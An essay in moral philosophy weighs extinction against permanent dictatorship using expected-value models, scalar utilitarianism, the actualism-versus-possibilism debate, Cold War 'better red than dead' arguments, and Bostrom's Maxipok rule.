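
The dictatorship described earlier contained 10^14 lives at a welfare of 1. If the good future also contains 10^14 lives, each at 100, its total welfare is 10^16. The dictatorship is worth only a hundredth of that, so a utilitarian could accept the risk of losing it for a 2% chance of the good future.

An act might shift one percentage point of probability from extinction to the bad future, and a tenth of a point from the good future to the bad one. In units of welfare, the gain from avoiding extinction is 0.01 × 10^14, or 10^12, which equals the lifetime welfare of ten billion people with excellent lives. The loss is 0.001 × (10^16 − 10^14), or 9.9 × 10^12, so the act does almost ten times as much harm as good. Population size cancels out of this comparison because it scales both the gain and the loss, so a large gain alone doesn't justify the act.

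Moving the zero, which is only a convention, would not change the result either. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, notes that for someone who maximises expected value, value is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, so we can multiply every value by the same positive number, or add the same number to all of them, without changing which act is best. Someone who feels that extinction deserves a terrible score could give it −100, the dictatorship −99 and the good future 0. Holding out would still be better at any p above 1%.

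*The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism* (Norcross 2006) gives an example that weakens the case for treating zero as special because it separates futures that are better than nothing from futures that are worse. Bart and Lisa are amoral gods, each about to create a world. Bart is choosing between a world worth +1 and a world worth −1, and Lisa between a world worth +1 and a world worth a billion. Each will toss a coin unless you persuade them to choose the better world, and you have time to talk to only one. Persuading Bart raises the expected value of his world by 1, while persuading Lisa raises hers by about half a billion. Norcross thinks it is clearly more important to talk to Lisa, although only Bart's choice is between a good world and a bad one.

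Replacing extinction with the dictatorship is a small improvement from a starting value of zero, and replacing the dictatorship with the good future is an improvement 99 times as large. A campaigner who can work on only one of them should therefore not choose the first just because it starts from zero.

### How good is the future people hold out for?

The analysis so far has assumed that a free humanity always reaches the good future, which favors holding out. But survival without a dictator might lead to a future much worse than the best one available. That possibility lowers the expected value of the gamble and makes the dictatorship look better by comparison.

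Forethought's model separates the chance of surviving this century, S, from the expected value of the future if we survive, F. On a scale where extinction counts as 0 and the best feasible future as 1, the expected value of the future is roughly S × F. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) puts S above 80% and F below 10%. If they are exactly 80% and 10%, eliminating every threat to survival would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while guaranteeing survivors the best feasible future would add 72%. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

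These figures make the dictator's offer more attractive. Suppose his regime is worth 1% of the best feasible future, and a free humanity would on average achieve 10% of it. If people would be holding out for that free future, we should assign it the value 1 on our scale, and d becomes 0.1. The engineers now need a 10% chance rather than 1%. Someone who is pessimistic about what people will do with their freedom therefore has more reason to settle.

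The circumstances of the choice might justify further pessimism. Forethought gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, while the badly run world has an F of 1% and a 38% risk. If people learn that a catastrophe would have happened without their intervention, they should become 95% confident that their world is badly run, which lowers their estimate of F from 10% to 1.9%. A world in which a tyrant's rockets are the only defence against an asteroid may well be badly run too. If a free future there is worth 1.9% and the dictatorship is still worth 1%, the break-even probability rises to about 53%.

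That figure shows how sensitive the result is, but no one should settle because of it. Forethought chose its numbers for illustration, and whatever makes the free future worse in a badly run world would probably make the dictatorship worse too. If both values fell in the same proportion, d would not change.

The same model shows why counting survival alone is misleading. Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, and a policy shifts 10 percentage points of probability from extinction to the dictatorship without affecting anything else. Survival rises to 90%, but the added futures are worth only 1% each, so F falls to 9% and the expected value of the future rises only from 8% to 8.1%. Forethought's definition of survival excludes futures worth less than a thousandth of the best feasible one, so a dictatorship worth 1% counts as survival, while one worth 0.05% counts as a catastrophe.

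### Must anyone do what is best?

A maximising utilitarian holds that we are morally required to choose the option with the highest sum. Norcross, also a utilitarian, rejects this. On his scalar version of the theory, acts are better or worse than one another by various amounts, and there is no further fact about which act is morally required.

One of Norcross's arguments is about giving to charity. Suppose Smith is wavering between giving 9% and 10% of his income, Jones is wavering between 11% and 12%, and the extra money would be the same in both cases. A utilitarian should put equal effort into persuading each of them. If there were a duty to give 10%, only Smith would be choosing between right and wrong, but a utilitarian who cares about what the money does has no reason to care about that difference. He thinks a line drawn at the best available act is just as arbitrary as one drawn at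 10%.

This matters when the options are close. Suppose d is 0.01 and the engineers have a 1.1% chance. A maximiser says that people ought to hold out and would act wrongly by settling, and says the same if the chance is 50%. A scalar utilitarian can add that the reason to hold out is 490 times as strong in the second case, because the difference in expected value is 0.49 instead of 0.001.

Scalar utilitarians offer less comfort to someone appalled that utilitarianism could require submission to a tyrant. When the only alternative is extinction, they say that submitting is better by the whole value of the dictatorship and that the moral reason to submit is correspondingly strong, although they don't say that people must submit. Norcross also leaves open how much weight people give to moral reasons relative to prudential or aesthetic ones, since he thinks no moral theory can settle that. So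 a scalar utilitarian might refuse the dictator out of pride without violating any duty, but would have to admit that accepting was morally better.

An obvious objection to scalar theories is that a government with a deadline needs to know what to do. Norcross replies that a theory can guide action by giving reasons. For example, the judgement that cauliflower is better for someone than pizza guides what they eat, and how it guides them depends on how much better the cauliflower is. Lawlor (2009), in *The rejection of scalar consequentialism*, accepts that scalar theories can guide action to some extent, but argues that abolishing "ought" would seriously weaken that guidance. He also thinks Norcross has shown only that consequentialists do not care about permissibility, which leaves open whether anything is permissible. *Degrees and Demands* defends an intermediate position, that morality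 makes demands but sometimes makes them in degrees.

Norcross does not want everybody to stop using the words "right" and "wrong". In *Morality by degrees* (2020), he allows that simple commands may have practical benefits, because many people find them easier to follow than reasons of varying strength. For example, a society might do better if its officials treated giving anyone permanent power as simply forbidden. He also proposes a contextualist account of "right", in which what the word refers to depends on the conversation. *Is Norcross Right about Right* finds this hard to reconcile with the passages where he rejects rightness altogether, and is not persuaded by his arguments against maximising either.

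This dispute matters little for the dictator's offer. Maximisers and scalar utilitarians who agree about d and p rank the options in the same order and agree on how much better one is than another. They disagree about whether someone who picks the worse option has done wrong.

### When people will not carry out the best plan

A harder problem for "ought" arises when p is low only because people will not do what they could. Suppose an alliance of governments could build a second set of rockets that would certainly work by spending a tenth of its income for ten years. But if it refuses the dictator's offer, its members will quarrel over the bill and build nothing. Refusing and building is worth 1, accepting is worth 0.01, and refusing without building is worth 0.

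The alliance's problem has the same structure as a standard example in ethics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces to the philosopher Holly Smith. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, somebody else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. If she agrees and writes nothing, the student will get no job. She could write the comments, but if she agrees, she won't write them.

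Actualists hold that an agent should choose the act that would have the best results given what she would actually do afterward, so they conclude that Procrastinate should decline and that the alliance should accept the dictator. Possibilists hold that an agent should do whatever is part of the best course of action she could carry out over her life, so they conclude that Procrastinate should agree and that the alliance should refuse the dictator and build.

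The main objection to possibilism is that following part of its advice can be disastrous. If the alliance refuses today, as possibilists say it ought to, but then does not build, everyone dies. Possibilists reply by distinguishing unconditional from conditional obligations. They say the alliance has an unconditional obligation to refuse and build, but given that it will not build, it ought to accept. Similarly, an adviser who knows that the alliance will quarrel should do the best she can, which may mean telling it to accept even though it ought to refuse. Fred Feldman compares this to advising a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. Nobody should tell the child to turn right if hundreds of lives depend on his turning right.

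This reply keeps the possibilist from recommending extinction to anyone who asks for advice. But the possibilist's practical advice now comes entirely from the conditional obligation, and it is the same advice the actualist gives.

Actualists face the opposite complaint, that they let people off too easily. On their view, the alliance escapes a duty to save a free world because its members are too selfish to pay. Actualists may even have to approve of serious wrongs. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could kill nobody on either day. An actualist has to say that he should kill one today. It is similarly strange to tell governments that they ought to enslave their descendants because they would otherwise fail to pay a bill they can afford. Actualists answer that ignoring how people will behave does too much harm, and in this case everyone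 would die.

Actualists and possibilists can agree in many political cases, because their dispute concerns an agent's own future choices. A minister in one small country cannot make the other governments pay. Possibilists focus on what an agent can control, so they treat the other governments' refusal as part of her circumstances, like the path of the asteroid. A possibilist minister can therefore vote to accept the offer for the same reason as an actualist one. The two sides still disagree about what the minister should do when the weakness is her own, and about what the alliance should do, if a group of governments can count as a single agent.

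In *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986), Jackson and Pargetter defend a version of actualism that gives both answers. In a passage reproduced in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they distinguish evaluating options from selecting the right set of options. The alliance ought to accept if the options are what it can do today, but it ought to refuse and build if the options are the plans it can carry out over ten years. It cannot do both, and Jackson and Pargetter agree that no ethical theory should make it impossible for people to do everything they ought to. They reply, in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that the alliance could still do everything it ought to. If it refused and then built the rockets, refusing would not have led to failure, so it would never have been obliged to accept.

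People who hold this view have to give up the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. Critics add that the view leaves unclear which of the two obligations people should act on. Cohen and Timmerman explain in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism* that the debate grew out of an argument that used the same principle to conclude that utilitarianism is incoherent.

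This version has another difficulty that affects choices between dystopia and extinction. Suppose that today the alliance can accept the dictator's offer, attack him, or start building rockets, which this time it would finish. If it did not accept, it would attack, and everyone would die. Someone who asks only whether the alliance should accept will conclude that it should, because not accepting would in fact mean attacking. Yet the alliance could build instead, which would be far better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the lumping problem. Jackson and Pargetter can say that the alliance ought to build, but only when the question covers all three options. A dictator therefore has an interest in presenting his offer as a choice between himself and extinction, so that nobody considers the third option.

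Philosophers called securitists take a middle position based on what an agent can control now. On their view, an agent may treat her own future failure as fixed only if no decision she could make today would prevent it. If the alliance could sign a treaty this week that forced its members to pay, then it could refuse and build, and it could not use expected quarrels to justify accepting the dictator. If no such treaty would hold, it should accept. Timmerman defends a hybrid view, which adds a practical "ought" to the moral one. The practical "ought" allows for a person's shortcomings, so she may practically ought to do something wrong now to stop herself from doing something worse later. On this view, accepting the dictator would be morally wrong for the alliance but still sensible.

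How often these views disagree depends on d. Suppose the rockets would have a 60% chance of working if the alliance built them. A possibilist who compares expected values uses that 60%, while an actualist first multiplies it by the chance that the alliance will actually build them. If d is 0.01, the product exceeds d as long as the chance of building is above about 1.7%, so actualists and possibilists both tell the alliance to refuse unless it is almost certain not to build. If d were 0.5, actualists would tell it to refuse only if the chance of building were above about 83%.

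## How was the choice argued during the Cold War?

A version of the dictator's offer worried people for most of the Cold War. Many in the West believed only nuclear weapons kept the Soviet Union from dominating the world, and many believed the same weapons would eventually destroy humanity. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), the philosopher Jefferson McMahan points out that the old debate over whether it was better to be "red" or dead greatly oversimplified the matter, because no policy choice was simply between the two. He still thought it important to rank the two outcomes, because the ranking helps determine how much extra risk of one people should accept to reduce the risk of the other.

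### Russell in 1945 and 1958

In October 1945 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell told readers of the magazine *Cavalcade* that he would prefer all the chaos of atomic war to "the universal domination of a government having the evil characteristics of the Nazis". According to *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* (Lackey, 1984), reports of Soviet conduct in East Germany and Poland had alarmed him. Russell wanted the other nations to form a confederation and make the Soviet Union join it. If it refused after being given time to consider carefully, he thought war would be justifiable.

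Over the next three years he added a utilitarian argument. He reasoned that once the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, a war in which both East and West used them would be likely sooner or later. A war fought while only one side had the bomb would do much less harm, so if those were the only alternatives, it was better to fight the smaller war first.

Russell's argument relied on the mistaken assumption that American bombs would quickly decide a preventive war. Lackey reports that the United States had two atomic bombs in 1945, thirteen in 1947 and no more than fifty in 1948. It also could not deliver them reliably. When its bombers practised a night raid on Dayton, Ohio, in 1948, not one completed the mission as planned. Lackey concludes that a preventive war would have massacred innocent Russians and left the Red Army in control of continental Western Europe. This would have brought about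 much of the Soviet domination that Russell wanted the war to prevent.

Scholars dispute whether Russell advocated starting a war. David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell proposed a conditional threat, which he hoped would make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy and so prevent a war. Lackey thinks there is virtually no difference between making such a threat and advocating war when the condition is that a great power give up its sovereignty. For a utilitarian, the difference depends on how likely the Soviet Union was to give in, since a threat that will probably fail is close to a decision to fight. By Blitz's account, Russell's estimates of the chance of war varied from low to high.

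By 1958 Russell was writing that if the only alternatives left were Communist domination and the extinction of the human race, domination was "the lesser of two evils". He could hold this view and still rank the atomic war he had in mind in 1945 above domination, without changing his opinion about what makes a future good, because that war would have left most of humanity alive. The United States then tested a fusion device in 1952, the Soviet Union followed in 1953, and an American test in 1954 contaminated more than 1,500 square miles of the Pacific. Russell gave a similar explanation in a 1959 interview, saying that he would have been prepared to use the early bombs on Russia and that they were not nearly as bad as the modern ones.

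He also thought extinction was likely. In February 1958 he gave the human race an even chance of still existing in forty years, according to an Associated Press report reprinted in International Socialist Review (1958). That is equivalent to a risk of about 1.7% a year. Humanity's survival to 1998 does not show that he was wrong, since he considered survival as likely as extinction.

### "Red" and "dead"

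"Better dead than red" appeared in print as early as 1930, when *The Nation* sarcastically suggested it as an epitaph for workers who might starve under a Tennessee businessman. The phrase spread in the United States in the late 1950s, during the arguments over Communism and disarmament. The earliest known English use of the opposite slogan, "better red than dead", is from August 1958, when the *Oakland Tribune* declared that it had lost whatever appeal it once had. People often credit the slogan to Russell, who attributed it to "West German friends of peace". The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which he helped to found, adopted it.

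Critics treated the second slogan as a plea for surrender. Christianity Today (1958) reported the view of Russell and the writer Philip Toynbee that domination was preferable to the prospect of nuclear war, and saw in it a drift to "an all-time low for moral expediency". Blitz notes that this left out the option Russell actually favoured, a movement for disarmament and the abolition of war. The philosopher Sidney Hook (1962) opposed giving up Western weapons unilaterally and disagreed with Russell about nearly everything else here, but he also thought the slogans left out the best option. He called the choice between war and surrender patently absurd, since the balance of terror was neither and might last until both sides agreed to disarm under proper controls.

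The slogans are also ambiguous about whose death they mean. Someone who says "better dead than red" may only mean that he himself would rather die than live under Soviet rule. Anthony Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), says he would not claim the right to disbelieve such a person, but he doubts that many people feel the same. People in Warsaw were already living with what the West would suffer if it surrendered to Soviet blackmail. Kenny asks whether anyone can believe that, even in the worst days of martial law, Poles wanted the West to end their agony by dropping a nuclear bomb on the city centre.

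As a moral judgement, the slogan has to justify killing other people, and Kenny thinks it cannot. He argues that a country that fought such a war would destroy its claim to have values worth fighting and dying for, and that its institutions would deserve no more loyalty than those of Hitler's Germany. Some defenders of nuclear weapons replied that a limited attack might kill twenty million people and still be better than totalitarian rule over the West, given how many deaths people had accepted in the war against Hitler. Kenny answers that Hitler's side caused most of those deaths, and that the new enemy could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The second answer also matters to a utilitarian, who would have to count some probability of an unlimited war in addition to the twenty million deaths.

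McMahan also argues against treating a private preference as decisive. Even if many people would rather die than live under the Soviets, domination would leave them able to choose death, whereas nuclear war would kill the people who wanted to live. If liberty is the reason for preferring death, it is odd to prefer the outcome that goes against what most people would choose. Worldview's *To the Summit—Reluctantly* reports a similar observation by the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, that a man may choose between liberty and death for himself but not for the whole human race.

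Hook objected that people who admired the resistance to Hitler had no good reason to condemn resistance to Communism. One reply was that Hitler's opponents could at least expect a free world to survive. Hook answered that there was reason to doubt that a new war would destroy everything, so this disagreement was about probabilities. Where extinction is likely, the analogy with the soldier who risks his life is weak because, as McMahan points out, each person may be willing to take the risk only if they assume that failure will not kill everyone.

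War might not have preserved freedom anyway. McMahan cites the historian Michael Howard's view that survivors would hardly notice the old differences between East and West, mainly because any regime that emerged in America after a nuclear war would be authoritarian. Hook, arguing the opposite side, had warned that the West, "unilateralists and all", might end up "both Red and Dead".

Most people seem to have agreed about which outcome was worse for the world. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Ethics of the Bomb* (1990) reports that, despite the slogan, most students thought all-out nuclear war would be worse for most people than Soviet domination. Those who defended deterrence usually said it made such a war very unlikely, while disarmament would make domination much more likely. This is only a classroom impression, but the philosophers' published arguments were similar.

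Announcing a preference can be dangerous even when everyone shares it. Russell compared nuclear brinkmanship to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each driver most wants the other to swerve, and the worst result for both is a collision. Lackey explains that being known as reasonable does not help, because an opponent who sees that you recognise the folly of holding firm expects you to swerve, and so gains by holding firm himself. A government that publicly preferred domination to war might therefore face more demands, although its preference was correct.

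### Lackey's factor of fifteen

Douglas Lackey tried to decide between American nuclear deterrence and unilateral nuclear disarmament by comparing expected deaths. He made the argument in "Missiles and Morals" (1982) and summarised it in *Immoral Risks* (1985). Under deterrence, the most likely nuclear war is one in which both sides fire, whereas if the United States has disarmed, it is a one-sided attack on the United States. Lackey estimated that the two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people.

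Let C be the number of deaths in the one-sided attack, q its probability after disarmament, and p the probability of a two-sided war under deterrence. Taking fifteen as the ratio,

expected deaths under deterrence = p × 15C

expected deaths under disarmament = q × C

Deterrence therefore does better only if p is less than q/15. If a disarmed America had a 30% chance of suffering a nuclear attack, deterrence would have to keep the chance of a two-sided war below 2%. Lackey did not believe deterrence reduced the danger anywhere near fifteenfold, so he concluded that utilitarianism condemned it.

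Because q cannot be greater than 1, deterrence loses the comparison whenever p is above one fifteenth, or about 6.7%, even if disarmament would certainly lead to an attack. On these assumptions, anyone who accepted Russell's even odds of extinction within forty years would have to reject deterrence. Lackey indicates his own view of p in a note to the later article. He imagines a nuclear winter, a collapse of the climate after a nuclear war, that kills 200 million people outside the United States. American drivers, who kill 20,000 people a year, would take ten thousand years to kill as many. He asks whether anyone can honestly believe that superpower deterrence could last longer than that without a catastrophe.

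The calculation counts only deaths, so a country that surrendered without a shot would score as well as a country at peace. Lackey says he considered nuclear blackmail and other effects elsewhere, though he thought deaths the primary effect. Adding a cost for domination can reverse the result. Suppose that deterrence carries a 1% chance of two-sided war, and that disarmament carries a 2% chance of a one-sided attack and a 20% chance of domination. If C is the number of deaths in a one-sided attack, expected deaths are 0.15C under deterrence and 0.02C under disarmament. Deterrence then comes out ahead only if domination is worse than losing 0.65C lives. If the chance of domination were 2% instead of 20%, domination would have to be worse than losing 6.5C lives.

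Russell Hardin and Gregory Kavka published criticisms in 1983. Hardin's paper was titled "Unilateral Versus Mutual Disarmament", and disarmament by both sides is missing from the fifteen-to-one comparison. A utilitarian has to compare all the available policies, so even if Lackey was right that unilateral disarmament was better than deterrence, another policy might have been better than either. Sterba describes another defence of unilateral disarmament, in which Lackey compared it with strategies he called victory and détente. Kavka's reply was titled "Doubts About Unilateral Disarmament". He had already published a theory of how to choose between the two disasters, which favoured deterrence.

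### Kavka's two disasters

In 1980 Kavka described a superpower's choice between keeping its nuclear weapons, which risks nuclear war, and giving them up, which risks domination by its rival. In his account domination was the larger risk, but he accepted that war was the worse outcome. He approached the problem as a utilitarian would.

He argued that two familiar rules could not plausibly be applied. Maximising expected utility requires numbers for the value and probability of each outcome, and nobody had reliable ones. The maximin rule, which recommends the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad, doesn't require numbers, but it ignores probabilities, which were what the two sides were arguing about. If the worst result of disarming is domination, maximin recommends disarming even when war is extremely unlikely under deterrence and domination is almost certain without it.

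Kavka's alternative applies when people lack reliable figures but are confident about which disaster is worse and which is more likely. Under his Disaster Avoidance Principle, which McMahan quotes, people should choose the option that "minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence". Kavka thought deterrence was more likely than disarmament to avoid both war and domination, so he concluded that deterrence was permissible from a utilitarian point of view.

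McMahan accepts that we may know only the order of the probabilities, but replies that this order may not be enough. The table gives two sets of invented estimates. In both, the most likely disaster is domination after disarmament, followed by war under deterrence, domination under deterrence, and war after disarmament. The last column assumes that at most one disaster happens.

| Estimates | Policy | Nuclear war | Soviet domination | Either disaster |
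|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Deterrence | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| First | Disarmament | 0.5% | 20% | 20.5% |
| Second | Deterrence | 18% | 5% | 23% |
| Second | Disarmament | 1% | 20% | 21% |

Kavka's principle favours deterrence on the first estimates and disarmament on the second, although the four probabilities are in the same order in both. Applying the principle requires knowing which policy has the lower total risk, which people can't work out from a ranking of the separate risks. Kavka also conceded that if nuclear war is very likely under deterrence, there is little hope of avoiding disaster, and people should try to make it smaller.

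McMahan prefers his own principle, which favours a policy that makes the worse disaster less likely, as long as it does not raise the chance of the lesser disaster by significantly more and has no other serious drawbacks. This principle nearly coincides with Kavka's, though it sounds like the opposite. Disarmament lowers the total chance of disaster exactly when the chance of domination rises by less than the chance of war falls. McMahan would allow it to rise by slightly more. On the first estimates, the chance of war falls by 1.5 points and the chance of domination rises by 19, so his principle does not support disarmament. On the second, the chance of war falls by 17 points and the chance of domination rises by 15, so both principles favour disarmament. Kavka and McMahan reached different conclusions mainly because they disagreed about the Soviet Union and the bomb.

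McMahan thought deterrence was dangerous because each side's accurate missiles threatened the other's, which gave both a motive to strike first. He also pointed to frequent false alarms, and argued that deterrence encouraged other countries to build bombs and kept the superpowers afraid of each other. He thought Soviet domination was less likely than his opponents believed, even if America disarmed. The Soviet Union would have had to subdue a large, hostile country that might rearm, while frightened neighbours built weapons of their own. He admitted it was "a matter of speculation" how far disarmament would raise the risk of blackmail.

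One objection to deterrence applies whatever the odds. To deter an attack, a country may have to intend to retaliate, and Kenny accepts the principle that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, rejects that principle for threats of this kind. He imagines a country that can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, although retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy humanity. The intention makes the attack very unlikely, and Kavka argues that forming it can be right when so much is at stake. In 1985, Lackey made a different objection to deterrence, on behalf of the people it puts at risk.

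### Counting people not yet born

Lackey's calculation counted only the people a war would kill. McMahan thought the larger reason for fearing nuclear war was that it might prevent future generations from existing. When he wrote his essay in 1983, he acknowledged that most scientists thought extinction unlikely, but he added in a later note that research on nuclear winter had since made it seem much more probable.

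Even a small chance of extinction changes the calculation. Suppose a one-sided attack kills 100 million people, and a two-sided war has a 1% chance of ending a future of 10^16 lives, the figure Bostrom gives for a billion years on Earth. The expected loss from the two-sided war is then 10^14 future lives, which is a million times the toll of the one-sided attack and makes Lackey's ratio of fifteen almost irrelevant.

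Some defenders of deterrence drew the opposite lesson. They argued that if nobody is born after a nuclear war, nobody misses anything, but people born under Soviet rule would suffer. A columnist in *The Times* wrote in 1983 that if the risks of deterrence were worth taking for ourselves, we need not shrink from taking them for our descendants.

McMahan finds a mistake in this argument, using a point from Parfit. If the Soviets came to dominate the world, people everywhere would meet different partners and conceive children at different times, so different children would be born. Eventually, nobody alive would have existed without the Soviet victory, so as long as their lives were worth living, they could not say that Soviet domination had made them worse off. Concern for their interests therefore cannot explain why it would be bad for future people to live under the Soviets.

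McMahan argues that an outcome can be bad even if nobody has a complaint about it. In his example, a policy gives people alive now some small benefits but permanently lowers the quality of life for later generations, who will all be different people from those who would have lived under a better policy. Nobody is worse off than they would have been, yet choosing the policy seems clearly wrong. The reason must be that one future is better than the other, although it is better for nobody in particular. From this impersonal point of view, McMahan says, it surely matters more that future people exist, with lives worth living, than that they escape Soviet rule.

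Like the critics of the asymmetry between miserable and happy lives, McMahan thinks we have some reason to create good lives. But he also gives other reasons to avoid extinction. If humanity could settle a second planet and double its future population, failing to do so would prevent about as many lives as extinction would. Yet extinction seems far worse. McMahan thinks this is because it would also end human culture and take much of the meaning from the lives of people now living. Soviet domination would allow some of this culture and meaning to continue, so these reasons also count in favour of surviving under it.

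A classical utilitarian needs a further premise to get from this ranking to disarmament, because permanent domination could also destroy a great deal of value, since it would affect just as many future people. McMahan adds, almost in passing, that Soviet domination "could not be expected to last forever". If it did last, and preserved only a hundredth of the value of a free future, then by the break-even formula certain domination would be better than a risk of extinction only if that risk were above 99%. If it ended after a few generations, even a tiny risk of extinction would be enough to make domination the better choice.

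### How long would Soviet rule have lasted?

According to *Quick and the Dead* in the journal *Worldview*, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament held that the West should be willing to risk "temporary dominance" by the Soviet Union to avoid annihilation. Lackey recalls a 1915 essay in which Russell imagined England disbanding its army and teaching passive resistance. Russell thought Germany might occupy the country but could hardly succeed in exploiting it. Lackey suggests that a power trying to dominate a non-nuclear nation might find active resistance just as discouraging.

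Hook thought resistance would fail. The resistance to Hitler could rely on countries that were still free or hostile to him, but none would remain after a Soviet victory. A Communist dictatorship organises its own underground to destroy the real one. A government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could also order a region to hand over its resistance movement or face immediate destruction, and people would comply for the same reasons they had disarmed.

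If the Soviet Union had ruled the world for seventy years, roughly as long as it actually existed, and those years had been worth nothing, humanity would have lost 0.007% of a million-year future. To maximize expected value, people should then have accepted certain domination to remove a 0.01% risk of extinction. Hook could have accepted this reasoning but rejected its conclusion, because he had reasons to think that Soviet rule would not end.

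Communist rule in Poland ended in 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, without a nuclear war. Kenny had compared surrender with the situation of the people of Warsaw, who outlived communist rule. This is good evidence against the belief that Soviet rule was permanent wherever it took hold. It is weaker evidence that a Soviet world government would have ended, because the regimes that fell had richer and freer rivals across the border, and their citizens could see how people lived there.

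## Is a permanent loss a fair price for less extinction risk?

Kavka advised people who face two disasters to minimise the chance that either happens. Nick Bostrom proposed a similar rule for humanity's future, which he called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an OK outcome. He counted an outcome as OK if it involved no existential catastrophe.

Bostrom stated the rule in a 2002 paper and published an argument about delay that supports it in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support 10^23 biological humans at a time, so every second's delay in settling it forfeits more than 10^13 lives. He still thought utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and people can speed up or slow down settlement only by years or decades, whereas a catastrophe could forfeit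 everything. If the usable future lasts a billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years, which is one percent of that future. Bostrom therefore concluded that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians.

Bostrom didn't extend this conclusion to utilitarians who care about existing people but not about adding new ones. For them, the harm of sudden extinction in 2003 would have been the loss of about forty years from each of six billion lives, which he put in the same range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. They would also have to weigh safety against speed, because only fast progress would let anyone now alive enjoy the benefits of settling space. In his 2013 paper on existential risk, he offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern.

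### One category for two failures

Extinction and a lasting dystopia are both existential catastrophes, so neither is an OK outcome. If the asteroid leaves only extinction or the dictator's permanent rule, the probability of an OK outcome is zero either way, so Maxipok gives no reason to prefer the dictator, whereas maximising utilitarianism gives a reason of strength d.

Under Maxipok, it is right to hold out if the engineers have any chance of success, even one in a million, but holding out maximizes expected value only when their chance is greater than d. Maxipok therefore gives the answer a utilitarian would give if d were zero. Using it as a shortcut does little harm when d is 0.01, because wrongly holding out loses at most a hundredth of the value of the good future, but when d is 0.5 the loss can be as much as half.

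The shortcut is more dangerous when the dystopia is far worse than extinction. Suppose the first of two plans has a 2% chance of the good future and otherwise leads to a dystopia with d = −1. The second has a 1% chance of the good future and otherwise leads to extinction. Following maxipok means choosing the first plan, although its expected value is −0.96 and the second plan's is 0.01.

### Strong World Government

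In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue that following Maxipok can also be a mistake when no dystopia is involved. In their example, new bioweapons would allow a small terrorist group to kill everyone on Earth. Nations could reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero by forming a strong world government. But the government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times.

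If the future without the government is worth 1, the expected values are

without the government = 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

with the government = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

The government is still the better choice under maxipok. A future worth 0.95 is not an existential catastrophe, and the government raises the chance of avoiding one from 99% to 100%.

The government has the higher expected value if the initial risk of extinction is high enough. At a risk of 10%, the future without the government is worth only 0.90, compared with 0.95 under the government. The two options are equally good at a risk of 5%. In general, giving up a fraction L of all future value to eliminate an extinction risk r is worthwhile only if r is greater than L. If some risk s would remain, L has to be less than (r − s)/(1 − s). For example, a government that reduced the risk from 10% to 6% would not be worth a 5% loss, because 0.94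 × 0.95 is about 0.893, slightly less than 0.90.

The example gives the risk for one century but makes the loss permanent. If the same 1% danger returned every century, humanity's chance of surviving it would be about 95.1% after five centuries and 94.1% after six. A permanent government would therefore be worth the 5% loss if the danger lasted six centuries or more. A temporary government would be worth it even for one century's risk. If humanity could last a million years and the government dissolved after a hundred, the loss would be 5% of the value of one century in ten thousand, or 0.0005% of the whole. MacAskill and Assadi suggest, among other measures, that major international treaties should lapse unless people reauthorise them.

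Maxipok also requires a line between tolerable and catastrophic losses. Bostrom's definition refers to a "drastic" loss of potential, which MacAskill and Assadi interpret in *Against Maxipok* as one that makes the future roughly as bad as extinction. Suppose a loss is drastic if it removes at least 90% of the future's value. The table applies both rules to a world government that would eliminate extinction risk.

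| Extinction risk without the government | Permanent loss with it | Value without | Value with | Expected value favours | Maxipok favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.99 | 0.95 | No government | Government |
| 10% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.95 | Government | Government |
| 1% | 89% | 0.99 | 0.11 | No government | Government |
| 99% | 91% | 0.01 | 0.09 | Government | No government |

In the third row, following Maxipok means sacrificing nearly nine tenths of the future to remove a 1% risk. In the last row, it means accepting almost certain extinction to avoid a government that would preserve a little of the future's value. Moving the line would change which cases go wrong, but a tiny difference in the loss could still reverse the recommendation.

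### Two kinds of impact

To separate the effects that Maxipok counts from those it leaves out, MacAskill and Assadi compare each act with a baseline in which people waste whatever time or money they control. Let P₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe under the baseline, and K₀ the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. Let P₁ and K₁ be the same quantities when people perform the act. Then

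change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

An act's existential impact is (P₁ − P₀) × K₀, and its trajectory impact is P₁ × (K₁ − K₀). Strong World Government has an existential impact of 0.01 × 1 = +0.01 and a trajectory impact of 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05, for a total of −0.04. With an initial risk of 10%, its existential impact rises to +0.10 and its trajectory impact stays at −0.05, for a total of +0.05.

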